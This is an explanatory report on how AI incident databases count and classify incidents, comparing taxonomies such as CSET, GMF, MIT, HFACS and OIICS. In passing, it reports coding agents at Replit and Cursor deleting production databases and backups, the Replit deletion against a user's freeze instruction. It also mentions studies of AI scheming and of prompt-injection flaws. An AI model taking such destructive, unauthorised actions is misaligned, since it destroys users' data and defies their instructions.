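The grouping also assumes that each group of articles is about one event. A composite story, which describes many events or a general pattern, is still accepted because the harm in it is real. In August 2026, for example, AIM added the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry that covers more than 300 reported incidents from July. General warnings, like the German forecast of job losses mentioned earlier, are recorded as hazards.

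The choice of what counts as one incident can greatly change an apparent trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. A language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, the nearly tenfold rise in entries became a rise from one individual case to three.

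Human editing reduced the problem in the AIID but didn't remove it. The same search found 12 AIID entries for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites. Mengesha and colleagues had the model estimate how many harmful conversations were behind these entries, and its estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of these conversations.

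### How the Agent Incident Registry was built

Kumar and colleagues made most of these choices explicit. They found 602 candidates by searching 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a human curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They also published which candidates went into each record, so that others can check or undo a merge.

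A record needs at least one source that the researchers could retrieve, with a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. The researchers set aside 52 leads without this support. The rule lets a reader see in seconds what a record is based on, but a quotation proves only that the source made a claim, not that the claim is true. Thirty records rest on secondary reports.

One record can cover an event, a vulnerability, a coordinated advisory or a whole campaign, however many victims it had. A vulnerability and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and requires a separate judgment about whether harm occurred. If attackers had exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, their campaign could have qualified for a second record.

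Three fields then separate matters that the word "incident" tends to blur.

| Field | What it records | Values, with number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Who or what acted | The agent acted (380); the AI was the target (69); a person acted on its output (36); someone only elicited a response (2) |
| Class | How the event became known | Responsible disclosure (199); attack or attempt in the wild (110); failure without an attacker (92); research demonstration (86) |
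| Realized harm | Whether a real party suffered a consequence | Yes or no |

Realized harm needs its own field because an incident's class doesn't determine whether harm occurred. One research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, so Kumar and colleagues coded the harm as realized. By contrast, an attack in the wild can fail and harm nobody. Agency is harder to judge, and they marked it as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total.

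A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't show whether two coders would agree independently. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security products for agents. The published quotations and merge decisions make it easier for outsiders to check whether the conflict affected the records.

### Linking reports with software

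Merging by hand is slow, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could help AIID editors. The software ranks existing incidents by how close their text is in meaning to a new report. The data were an October 2024 copy of the AIID, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after issues were removed. The researchers trained several models on three quarters of the data and tested them on 475 items.

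The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for BM25, a standard method that relies on shared words. The best model needed the full text to do this well, reaching only 77.2% from titles alone. Judging by another score, which gives more credit for a higher rank, the correct incident came first about 95% of the time. In a separate test that added training reports in date order, the top-three figure dipped to 88.3% before reaching 95.3% with all the training data.

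These are good results for an editor who wants a shortlist. They don't show that software could count incidents, because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The test therefore didn't measure whether the model could recognize a new incident, which is the step that adds one to the count. Russo and colleagues left a trial in the AIID's actual workflow for future work.

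Other projects have tried to automate that decision. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to keep only articles that identify an actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. This should exclude many general warnings and composites. A second model then predicts whether two articles describe the same incident.

Social media posts are harder to sort into incidents because they are short and many users have similar complaints. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reduces 895 reports of apparent scheming by AI systems to 698 incidents. One step merges groups of posts that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts are similar enough. If two people lost files to the same agent in the same month, this step could easily merge their reports into one incident. The researchers acknowledge both wrongly merged incidents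 and missed duplicates, and they reviewed 14 viral cases by hand so that the most repeated stories would not inflate the total.

### Ten reports, three counts

An invented example shows how far the rules alone can move a count. Suppose that one company's robotaxis, all running the same software, generate ten reports in four months. Three coders each apply a different rule:

- **Failures:** count only realized harm, and treat repeats with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as one incident.
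- **Events:** count each separate event that involved harm or near harm, and attach later reports to it.
- **Coverage:** count each group of reports that covers the same matter within four days, and include hazards. This resembles AIM's method without the final check against existing entries.

The numbers in the last three columns show which incident each report belongs to.

| Report | Failures | Events | Coverage |
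|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: local news says a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and delayed a patient's treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 March: a national newspaper covers the same event | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 March: a regulator opens an investigation into it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 April: a robotaxi blocks a second ambulance, delaying another patient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 April: a paramedic posts about the second delay | 1 | 2 | 3 |
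| 15 May: a police officer moves a stalled robotaxi just before an ambulance arrives | Not counted | 3 | 4 |
| 1 June: researchers make a robotaxi stall on a test track | Not counted | Not counted | 5 |
| 2 June: the first patient sues | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 June: a magazine retells all three street events | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 5 July: a union warns that larger fleets could cost lives | Not counted | Not counted | 8 |
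| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **8** |

All three coders read the same reports and made no mistakes. An engineer who wants a list of distinct faults to fix needs the first count, and a city that wants to know how often ambulances get stuck needs the second. The third count mostly measures how much attention events received. It includes the March event three times because a regulator investigated it and a patient sued, and it includes the magazine's retelling as another incident.

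Coders who want to learn about causes should usually record each event separately and give suspected repeats a shared identifier. They can then produce either of the first two counts from the same data. Someone who merged the events would have to reread the ten reports to separate them.

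## What existing AI incident taxonomies record about causes

A city that recorded each robotaxi event separately would learn how often its ambulances get stuck, but not why the cars stop in their way. Learning why requires categories for causes, and most coders will look for an existing taxonomy before writing their own. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), and two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks compiled from published sources. According to Sidhu and colleagues, GMF and MIT's "causal" taxonomy classify why an incident occurred, while the CSET taxonomy and MIT's "domain" taxonomy classify the harm.

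### CSET: detailed on harm, thin on cause

CSET built its taxonomy mainly to establish whether an AI system harmed anyone, and how. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work before publication. The field list in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* has more than 50 entries. Many concern the harm, including whether it was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage), who suffered it, how many people died, and whether it affected a minor or a protected group.

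Only a few fields concern the cause. Annotators record whether the harm followed directly from the technology's behavior and might not have happened if the technology had acted differently. A "yes" means that the AI contributed to the harm, but doesn't explain why it behaved as it did. Annotators also record whether anyone designed the system to do harm, which separates scam tools from systems that malfunctioned. The autonomy field is more useful to a designer. It distinguishes systems that run without simultaneous human oversight, systems that a person can override in real time, and systems that only inform a person who then decides.

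Annotators usually leave the field for abnormal operating conditions blank. According to the instructions, they will probably lack the information for the field on AI tools and methods and should enter "unclear".

An earlier edition did have a field for causes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results for about 100 incidents, with more than one cause allowed for each:

- **Specification (45 incidents):** the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator really intended.
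- **Robustness (35):** the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
- **Assurance (16):** people could not adequately monitor or control the system.
- **Unknown or unclear (22).**

An annotator could reasonably assign all three causes to the Replit deletion. The agent acted against its user's instructions, it may have reacted badly to a confusing input, and Lemkin had no lock to stop it. Categories this broad fit most failures, so an engineer can learn little from them about any particular one. Annotators also left the cause unknown for surprisingly few incidents, given how little technical detail the press usually provides.

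The current edition has no such field. This fits the aims Paeth and colleagues describe for it, which were to identify harm and reduce variation between annotators. Better definitions and examples reduced the variation but never eliminated it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

The share of AIID incidents annotated with CSET's taxonomy has fallen as the database has grown. According to McGregor, the original taxonomy covered every incident in the database when it launched in 2021. By 2024, the current edition covered 214 of more than 750. CSET meant these annotations to illustrate what is possible, so it may never have intended to annotate every incident.

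### How GMF infers technical causes from news

GMF is the only AIID taxonomy that attempts a technical diagnosis. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* ("open source" here means publicly known), Pittaras and McGregor note that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. They therefore start from the system's purpose, which reports usually include, and work toward what reports usually omit.

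GMF has three lists of labels: the system's goals, such as translation; its methods and technologies, such as a neural network; and its technical failure causes, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the system's learned patterns stop holding. Coders can add a label when none fits. They then proceed as follows:

1. Read the system's goal from the report.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal, and see which technologies coders assigned to them.
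3. Combine these precedents with expert knowledge of such systems to choose the likely technologies.
4. Retrieve earlier incidents that share those technologies, and see which failure causes coders assigned.
5. Choose the likely failure causes, again with expert knowledge.

The coder marks every label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. Each label also includes the passage that supports it and space for comments on the reasoning.

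Pittaras and McGregor work through an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal is clearly translation. One report mentions that Facebook had switched to neural networks for translation, and another passage says that Arabic is hard to translate because it has many dialects. Precedents include gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. From this evidence and their knowledge of how such systems learn, the coders arrive at two failure causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

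Expert judgment helps here because a specialist can connect the dialects to a shortage of examples in the training data, which a developer can investigate. A lay reader would learn only that Arabic is difficult. The supporting passages also let a later coder see how much of the diagnosis came from the report and how much from the specialist.

### Where the inference becomes a guess

An expert can explain why translation systems tend to make errors like this one, but can't establish from general knowledge alone what went wrong that day. Software that misidentified the dialect before translation began could have led to the same arrest, and a coder couldn't tell from news reports which error occurred. The cause is plausible, so "potential" is the right label unless Facebook's records confirm it.

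The precedents make this worse because they are partly guesses themselves. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential", and coders assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident. If a coder labels a translation error as "distributional bias" because earlier coders did so, the next coder finds another precedent without any new evidence. The cause can then seem typical of translation systems simply because coders expect it.

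Comparing coders' diagnoses with what developers later disclosed would be a good test, but public disclosures are scarce. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyzed 962 AIID incidents, and only 48 were tagged as having a response from a developer, deployer or other party. Many of these responses are probably apologies or promises with no technical explanation. The study dealt with this by using news stories to learn how companies and others react to incidents, because news stories are much better evidence of reactions than of an incident's details.

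Agreement between GMF coders wouldn't prove their labels correct either. Pittaras and McGregor plan to let new annotators see labels from people with other expertise. This should help the new annotators think of more possibilities, but their labels would no longer be independent. Pittaras and McGregor also treat strong disagreement as a sign that the system was opaque. That may often be right, but a vague label would cause disagreement too.

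Anyone counting GMF causes should therefore separate known causes from potential ones. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "distributional bias" as a known cause in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25, so adding them together would raise the count by nearly two thirds. Even some "known" causes are questionable. "Lack of transparency" is listed for 42 incidents, but a system's opacity usually explains why nobody could diagnose or fix a fault, not why it occurred.

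GMF also fits only some of the incidents in the database. Paeth and colleagues point out that it concerns technical failures, while many incidents involve tools that worked as designed, such as a deepfake generator used by a propagandist. In 2024 it covered 188 incidents. The need for expertise is a bigger obstacle than the time each incident takes. The first batch relied on researchers and engineers with PhD-level knowledge, while Pittaras and McGregor report that coding an incident takes three to five minutes if the labels already exist and 20 to 30 if coders have to create them.

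### MIT's causal taxonomy says little about causes

The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity responsible (AI, human or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Its domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, although the copy in the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists 23. A language model assigns the codes, which explains why coverage is much better than for CSET or GMF. The AIID's *MIT* page shows codes for 988 incidents.

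| Field | Codes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI (699); human (281); other (8) |
| Intent | Unintentional (560); intentional (416); other (12) |
| Timing | Post-deployment (958); pre-deployment (22); other (8) |

Timing is nearly useless for comparing incidents, because 97% are coded as post-deployment. Systems mostly harm people after deployment, so the code tends to record when the harm occurred, though the mistake behind it may have happened much earlier. MIT's definition of pre-deployment risk includes the example of programming errors that leave a model vulnerable, but an incident in which someone exploits such an error would still happen after deployment.

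The entity field has a similar problem. "AI" covers decisions and actions by the system, while "human" covers poor choices of training data, malicious design and improper use. If a hiring system rejects women because its developers trained it on biased records, both labels fit, but the coder has to pick one. The technology was therefore not necessarily at fault in all of the 699 incidents (71%) attributed to AI.

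Intent is more useful because it separates scams and propaganda from malfunctions. Someone studying malfunctions will want to exclude the 416 intentional cases first.

The domain taxonomy is usually classed as a harm taxonomy, but it mixes uses of AI ("fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation"), harms ("unfair discrimination") and properties of the system ("lack of capability or robustness"). Lack of capability or robustness, numbered 7.3, is the largest subdomain, with 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7, which covers AI safety, failures and limitations. Nearly every malfunction coded in that domain therefore has the same label, whether it involves a car, a chatbot or a coding agent.

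The Replit event is in 7.3, but 7.1 would also be defensible, since it covers systems that act in conflict with their users' goals and the agent deleted data after Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Choosing between inability (7.3) and conflicting goals (7.1) requires knowing why the agent issued the command, which nobody outside Replit has been able to establish. Sidhu and colleagues write that MIT designed these categories for risks that might arise, and that adapting such categories to events that already happened remains an open problem.

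MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for ten types of harm, adapted from CSET's. The scores help rank incidents but do not record causes.

### What AIM and AIAAIC record instead

The OECD's AIM has no field for causes. Its software assigns the AI principles at stake, industries, affected stakeholders, harm types, business function and the system's task. Its entry for the Replit deletion lists five principles, including "robustness & digital security" and "accountability", but these only indicate which principles the event touches, not why it happened. The entry lists the system's tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", and neither label indicates that the system could alter a live database.

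Any causal information is in the generated text. The entry's rationale attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", although no account of the event describes misuse. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar event in April 2026, in which an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a rental software company's data. According to the summary, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. An engineer would also notice that the agent was evidently able to delete the backups as well as the database, but searching AIM's fields would not find other cases with that weakness.

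AIAAIC's editors and contributors record the affected sector, the issues an incident raises (such as privacy or ethics) and its impacts. These categories help people find cases, but *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) notes that open contributions have led to inconsistent terms. That study built its own categories for causes from AIAAIC's narratives.

### Causes in 202 privacy and ethics incidents

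The researchers downloaded AIAAIC's reports of incidents from 2023 and 2024, selected those labeled as privacy or ethics issues, and kept 202 after screening. Each week, two of them read a batch of reports line by line and coded it independently, then met to resolve disagreements and revise the codes. The final codebook has 16 causes in five groups, and an incident can have several causes.

| Group of causes | Incidents | Examples |
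|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 117 (58%) | Using people's data without informed consent; breaking the law; weak data protection |
| Human | 69 (34%) | Making deepfakes to harass someone; trusting an output without checking it |
| AI technical | 25 (12%) | Hallucinations and malfunctions; bias |
| Developer | 10 (5%) | Building in an invasive or unethical function |
| Governmental | 8 (4%) | Gaps in the law; authorities using AI to sway opinion |
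| No cause reported | 15 (7%) | |

The main contribution of *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* is to record causes outside the model as well. In one case, a facial recognition system misidentified a woman as a banned shoplifter, and staff told her to leave even though she had shown three forms of photo identification. A GMF coder would record the system's error. The study also records that people trusted the system too much, which a shop can correct without changing the software.

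The percentages need more caution. Privacy complaints are often about consent, so selecting privacy incidents almost guarantees a large organizational share. The researchers also checked 20 reports without the privacy or ethics label and found that 12 met their definitions of such incidents. They judged that these 12 followed the same patterns, but at that rate the study may have left out about as many eligible incidents as it included.

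The causes recorded also depend on what outsiders can see. A journalist can read a company's terms of service and find that it never asked for consent, but can't inspect a model's training data, so the reports may understate how often causes are technical. This would also explain how the researchers found a cause in 93% of incidents even though accounts as detailed as those of EchoLeak leave technical questions open.

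Several of the categories also assign blame more than they explain. "Legal non-compliance" and "poor business ethics" are judgments about a company's conduct that don't identify the decision that led to the harm. One example under "lack of trust in AI" is South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, which the government delayed after more than 56,000 parents objected. Their distrust caused the controversy, but it didn't lead an AI system to harm anyone.

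### Taxonomies built from agents' own logs

Researchers who run agents themselves can avoid most of these gaps because they have the execution trace, a step-by-step record of what the agents wrote and did. The best-known taxonomy based on traces is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of 2025, which covers systems in which several language models work together. It divides failures to complete a task into 14 modes in three categories. To test its consistency, three annotators independently labeled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

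Fifteen traces is a small test, and later work suggests that this level of agreement is hard to maintain. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condensed MAST into four categories that annotators can observe in a trace. Three annotators with software backgrounds practiced on examples, then independently marked every category that applied, chose a primary one, and identified the earliest step where a repair could have helped. Their kappa for the primary category was 0.62. All three chose the same step in about 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in about 96%. A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and could overrule the majority.

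The two kappas come from different tasks and versions of the statistic, so the difference between them is only suggestive. Still, 0.62 is modest agreement for trained people with a full log and four options. Part of the difficulty is surely that they had to choose one primary category, since a failure with several contributing factors may not have a single right answer. Coders working from news stories have far less information and are unlikely to do better on the same question.

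*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) similarly required three experts, who divided the logs between them, to name the one agent and the one step most responsible for each failure and give a reason. They flagged every case they were unsure about, and the group discussed those cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. These flags resemble GMF's "potential" label, except that the experts could return to the log to resolve their doubts.

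Researchers can also use traces to estimate how many cases a taxonomy needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the broad and narrower categories, but only 81% of the specific labels. Samples of 500 found 95% on average, and samples of 2,000 found 99%. The rarest labels included misreading a tool's output and poor sharing of information. This suggests a few dozen well-documented incidents could support the main headings of a taxonomy for agents, while finding the rarest causes could take hundreds or thousands. However, the test could count only labels the researchers had already found, and real incidents are likely to be more varied than these runs.

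Trace-based taxonomies also miss some causes. A complete log of Lemkin's session would show the destructive command and perhaps what prompted it, but not why Replit had let drafts write to live data. Traces are most useful for identifying what Ezell and colleagues call cognitive errors, while the 202-incident study deals mostly with the organizations around the system.

### The Replit deletion under three schemes

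The AI Incident Database has applied only MIT's codes to the Replit event. The CSET and GMF entries below follow those schemes' published definitions.

| Scheme | Field | Entry | Would it help prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm linked to the technology | Yes | No |
| CSET | Autonomy | Acted independently; unclear whether Lemkin could have intervened in time | Partly: raises the question of a confirmation step |
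| CSET | Designed to do harm | No | No |
| CSET | Tools and methods | Language model; otherwise unclear | No |
| CSET | Abnormal conditions | Code freeze | Partly: raises the question of what enforced it |
| CSET | Description of the system | Free text | Yes, if it mentions the shared database |
| GMF | Goal | Code generation (known) | No, but it helps find similar cases |
| GMF | Technology | Transformer (potential) | No |
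| GMF | Failure cause: access | "Unsafe exposure or access", or a new label for the shared database (known) | Yes |
| GMF | Failure cause: reason for the command | No label; no explanation is probable | No |
| GMF | Supporting passage and comments | SaaStr's statement that drafts and the live app shared a database | Yes |
| MIT causal | Entity | AI | No |
| MIT causal | Intent | Unintentional | No |
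| MIT causal | Timing | Post-deployment | No |

The clearly useful cells all concern the shared database, and two of the three are free text. The platform normally used a shared database, so an annotator who followed the definition of the CSET field for abnormal conditions would record the freeze but leave out the database, which made the deletion possible. Any scheme that records only abnormal conditions will miss hazards that users have come to regard as normal.

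GMF does best, if the coder thinks of access as a technical failure. Its retrieval step would probably not help much, because code generation isn't among the five most common goals in the GMF data. The AIID's automatic search for similar text is no substitute, because for the Replit event it returns incidents involving image software that labeled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that ended up in a fountain, and YouTube's ban of a chess channel. An editor, not the search, made the comparison with Gemini CLI.

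The published MIT codes describe the agent's act, but they could also have described an earlier human decision. Before Lemkin's agent ran any command, people at Replit had decided how drafts and live data were connected. Coding that decision as "human" and "pre-deployment" would at least direct an engineer toward the platform's design. MIT's definitions allow both readings, so a codebook would have to specify which event in the causal chain to code.

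### Why categories based on technology age

GMF's technology labels date from a period when cars and cameras dominated news about AI incidents. The most common known technologies are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50) and convolutional neural networks (47), which are mainly used for images. By contrast, MIT reports that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

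Some old labels fall out of use. A new label can also become too common to be informative. "Transformer", the design behind most current language models, would apply to the Replit agent, to Gemini CLI and to a chatbot that invents court cases. Even if coders applied it correctly every time, it would not help explain why these systems failed in different ways.

Because GMF lets coders add labels, it can avoid the large "other" category that Sidhu and colleagues predict for fixed schemes. But someone then has to recode the old incidents. Otherwise the count for a new label starts at zero when the label is added, and the later rise looks like a trend. Sidhu and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem, since categories become obsolete if they are never revised, but constant revision makes it hard to compare years.

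Categories that describe a system's position, such as its autonomy or access, last longer than technical ones. CSET's autonomy levels apply as well to a robotaxi as to a coding agent, and so would a field for whether the system could change live data. Avoiding technical terms isn't enough, though. MIT's categories of entity, intent and timing won't go out of date, but they are too general to explain much.

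### Several taxonomies or one standard

The AIID invites outside groups to contribute their own taxonomies because McGregor expected reasonable people to classify incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that conflicting definitions of an incident create friction because legal duties depend on them, but taxonomies can coexist when they address different questions. For example, a regulator interested in injuries to children and an engineer interested in database permissions don't need the same categories.

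Agarwal and Nene argue for a standard schema and taxonomy, with critical digital infrastructure in mind. Databases differ in structure and level of detail, which makes it hard to combine them or compare sectors. The same problem can arise within a single database, as it does in the AIID. To find out how often generalization failures, in which a system does badly on cases unlike its training data, lead to physical injury, a researcher needs incidents with both a GMF cause and a CSET harm code. In 2024 the AIID had at most 188 of these, and fewer if the groups had coded different incidents.

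A single standard would solve that problem only if it were detailed enough to be useful. If every incident database adopted MIT's three causal fields, their records would be comparable, but none would include the shared database. It seems better to standardize the facts that coders record, such as what the system could access and who could stop it, and let different groups add their own interpretations.

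Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), new taxonomies should not largely duplicate existing ones, their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and ideally coders should be able to map their categories to those of other major taxonomies. Categories should also describe incidents without blaming anyone, which would rule out "poor business ethics". When one scheme is much coarser than another, coders can map only from the detailed scheme to the coarser one. A coder could work out MIT's codes from a detailed record of the Replit event, but could not reconstruct the record from the codes.

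## How occupational safety, aviation and near-miss schemes code causes

Statisticians and accident investigators were coding free text decades before anyone kept a database of AI incidents. Their schemes differ because they serve different purposes. US labor statisticians want comparable figures on hundreds of thousands of injuries a year, so they code only how each injury happened. Aviation investigators have far fewer cases and far more detail on each, so they can also code what supervisors and managers did. People who collect near misses need a way to record what stopped the harm, which most AI taxonomies lack.

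### Four questions for employers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has surveyed employers about work injuries since 1972. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, puts the yield at more than 200,000 descriptions of injuries and illnesses a year. Employers who receive the survey must answer by law. For each case that led to days off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, they fill in a case form. The current version, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, 2025*, has four open questions:

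- **What was the employee doing just before the incident?** The employer should include tools, equipment and materials, as in "climbing a ladder while carrying roofing materials".
- **What happened?** One of the examples is "When ladder slipped on wet floor, worker fell 20 feet".
- **What was the injury or illness?** The employer should name the body part and be more specific than "hurt" or "sore".
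- **What object or substance directly harmed the employee?** Examples include a concrete floor and chlorine.

Each question covers one kind of fact, and the examples show employers how much detail is enough. This addresses well the worry of Sidhu and colleagues that open questions with little guidance produce uninformative reports. The form handles missing facts less well. Employers can tick a box if they can't determine the time of the event, but should leave the question about the object blank if it doesn't apply. A coder who finds a blank there can't tell whether no object was involved or the employer skipped the question.

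Coders turn the answers into codes from the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS). OIICS has separate lists for the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source, meaning the object or substance responsible.

| Field | Employer's answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | "fractured right arm" | 124, fractures |
| Part of body | "fractured right arm" | 420, arm |
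| Event | "slipped on wet floor and fell" | 4312, fall, slipping |
| Source | "wet floor" | 6624, surface |

With these codes, a statistician can count broken arms, falls or injuries from floors, and can combine the codes to count arms broken in falls. None of the codes records that the worker was mopping, which is presumably why the floor was wet, so a fall caused by a leaking roof could have been given the same codes.

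The codes therefore describe how the injury happened but not why. None of the four questions covers training, supervision, staffing or maintenance. If the employer had volunteered that a manager wanted the gym mopped in a hurry, the four codes couldn't have recorded it. The form also records when the employee was hired and when the shift began. Researchers can use these fields to check whether new or tired workers get hurt more often, but a comparison across many cases doesn't establish why this worker fell.

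### Rules for choosing between codes

Many injuries fit several codes, so coders need rules for choosing one. *Coding Selection Rules*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the rules for the version of OIICS that BLS used until 2022. If a worker fractures a wrist and sprains a finger, coders record the fracture because it is more severe. If a cut becomes infected, they record the cut because it came first. For events, they follow a fixed ranking that puts transportation incidents before fires, so they code a crash in which the vehicle burns as a transportation incident.

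A ranking like this makes coders more consistent, but it drops the fire from the event code and doesn't reflect which event mattered more. The rules for sources can mislead in a similar way. When a worker slips on ice in a parking lot and breaks a wrist, coders enter the parking lot as the source and the ice as the "secondary source", even though the ice is what the employer could most easily have dealt with.

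The OIICS rules don't eliminate disagreement. Oh reports that two experts coding identical narratives agreed only about 70% of the time. OIICS coders have short answers to specific questions and rules for hard cases, so coders working from a news story about an AI incident and a page of definitions should expect to agree less often.

### The four levels of HFACS

Aviation investigators wanted to record the causes behind human error, which OIICS leaves out. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) write that human error plays some part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, and that stopping at "aircrew error" is like telling patients only that they are "sick". Their system, HFACS, builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident follows from failures at several levels of an organization, some of which may have gone unnoticed for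 a long time. Shappell and Wiegmann developed the categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined them with data from other military and civilian bodies.

They mention the January 1982 crash of an airliner into the Potomac River in Washington. The first officer said the engine instruments did not look normal. The captain repeatedly dismissed this and took off in icing conditions with too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled. The table shows how a coder could enter the crash.

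| Level | Categories | Potomac crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors (skill-based, decision, perceptual); violations (routine, exceptional) | Decision error: the captain continued the takeoff |
| Preconditions | Mental and physical state; limits of ability; poor crew coordination; lack of readiness for duty | Poor crew coordination: the captain dismissed the warnings |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; inappropriate planning; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | Inappropriate planning: possibly a domineering captain paired with a junior first officer |
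| Organizational influences | Management of resources; climate; operating processes | Not stated |

Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash only under supervision. The entries for unsafe acts and preconditions apply their definitions to the facts they give.

The supervision entry is the most useful, because an airline can change how it pairs crews but can do nothing about a captain who died in the crash. It is also the least certain. Shappell and Wiegmann acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address crew pairing, but argue that it was worth exploring. HFACS works well as a list of things to explore, but a coder who ticks the box on the same evidence records a possible cause as a finding, much as GMF coders can treat a "potential" cause as a precedent.

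Some categories also overlap. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after its crew became absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light and did not notice that they were descending. Shappell and Wiegmann cite the crash as a failure of crew coordination, which is a precondition. But they list fixation on a task both as a lapse of attention that leads to skill-based errors and as an adverse mental state, so two careful coders could put the same lapse on different levels.

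### How well HFACS coders agree

Cohen (2017), in *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, reviewed 14 studies that measured agreement between people using HFACS or an adaptation of it. Most reported acceptable agreement, but results varied widely. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* reports kappas from 0.440 to 0.826 across categories for 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Agreement was much lower in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), a test in a small military air traffic control organization. By Cohen's account, controllers agreed on 36.1% of codes and human factors specialists on 34.5%, so expertise in human factors did not improve agreement. In another of the 14 studies, people who later recoded the same material matched their own earlier codes only 44.6% of the time.

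Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, ran a large test and judged the system reliable. The developers of HFACS co-wrote the study, and one of them, Shappell, supervised Cohen's dissertation. The study's design probably explains more of the good result than its authorship. The participants were 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day HFACS workshops. They classified 95 causal factors, five for each of the 19 categories in the later version of HFACS. These causes had already been identified and written out separately, and each had a category that fitted it.

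People who code AI incidents rarely start from such a list. They first have to find the causes in a narrative, which Cohen expects to lower agreement. Cohen also found that agreement tended to be higher when coders had more training and kept close to the original categories.

The way researchers calculate agreement can also make a long list of codes look more reliable than it is. A US military version of HFACS has 147 codes at its finest level. Suppose that two coders each apply three codes to an accident and have none in common. They still agree on 96% of the list, because neither of them applied the other 141 codes. In tests of the military version, coders agreed well on which codes to leave out but poorly on which to apply. Anyone reading an agreement figure for an AI taxonomy should check whether it includes the codes that nobody used.

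### Causes that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight can also distort HFACS coding. Coders know how the flight ended, and this can make an ordinary decision look reckless. Airlines must have paired strong-willed captains with junior first officers on many flights that landed safely, and nobody coded those flights as badly planned. Without data on those flights, a coder can't tell whether the pairing made a crash more likely. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, has argued that classifying errors mostly relabels them, because the label leaves out why the action made sense to the person at the time. Labelling the supervisor's decision instead of the pilot's doesn't solve this, since the supervisor's decision looks worse in hindsight too.

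The criticism seems right about what a single code can prove, but the upper levels can still help during an investigation. An investigator who has "failure to correct a known problem" on a list is more likely to ask who knew about the problem. The list helps much less afterwards. Cohen notes that people often apply HFACS to causal factors that others recorded without it, and a coder can't recover the answer to a question that no investigator asked. A low count of organizational causes may therefore mean only that investigators seldom looked for them.

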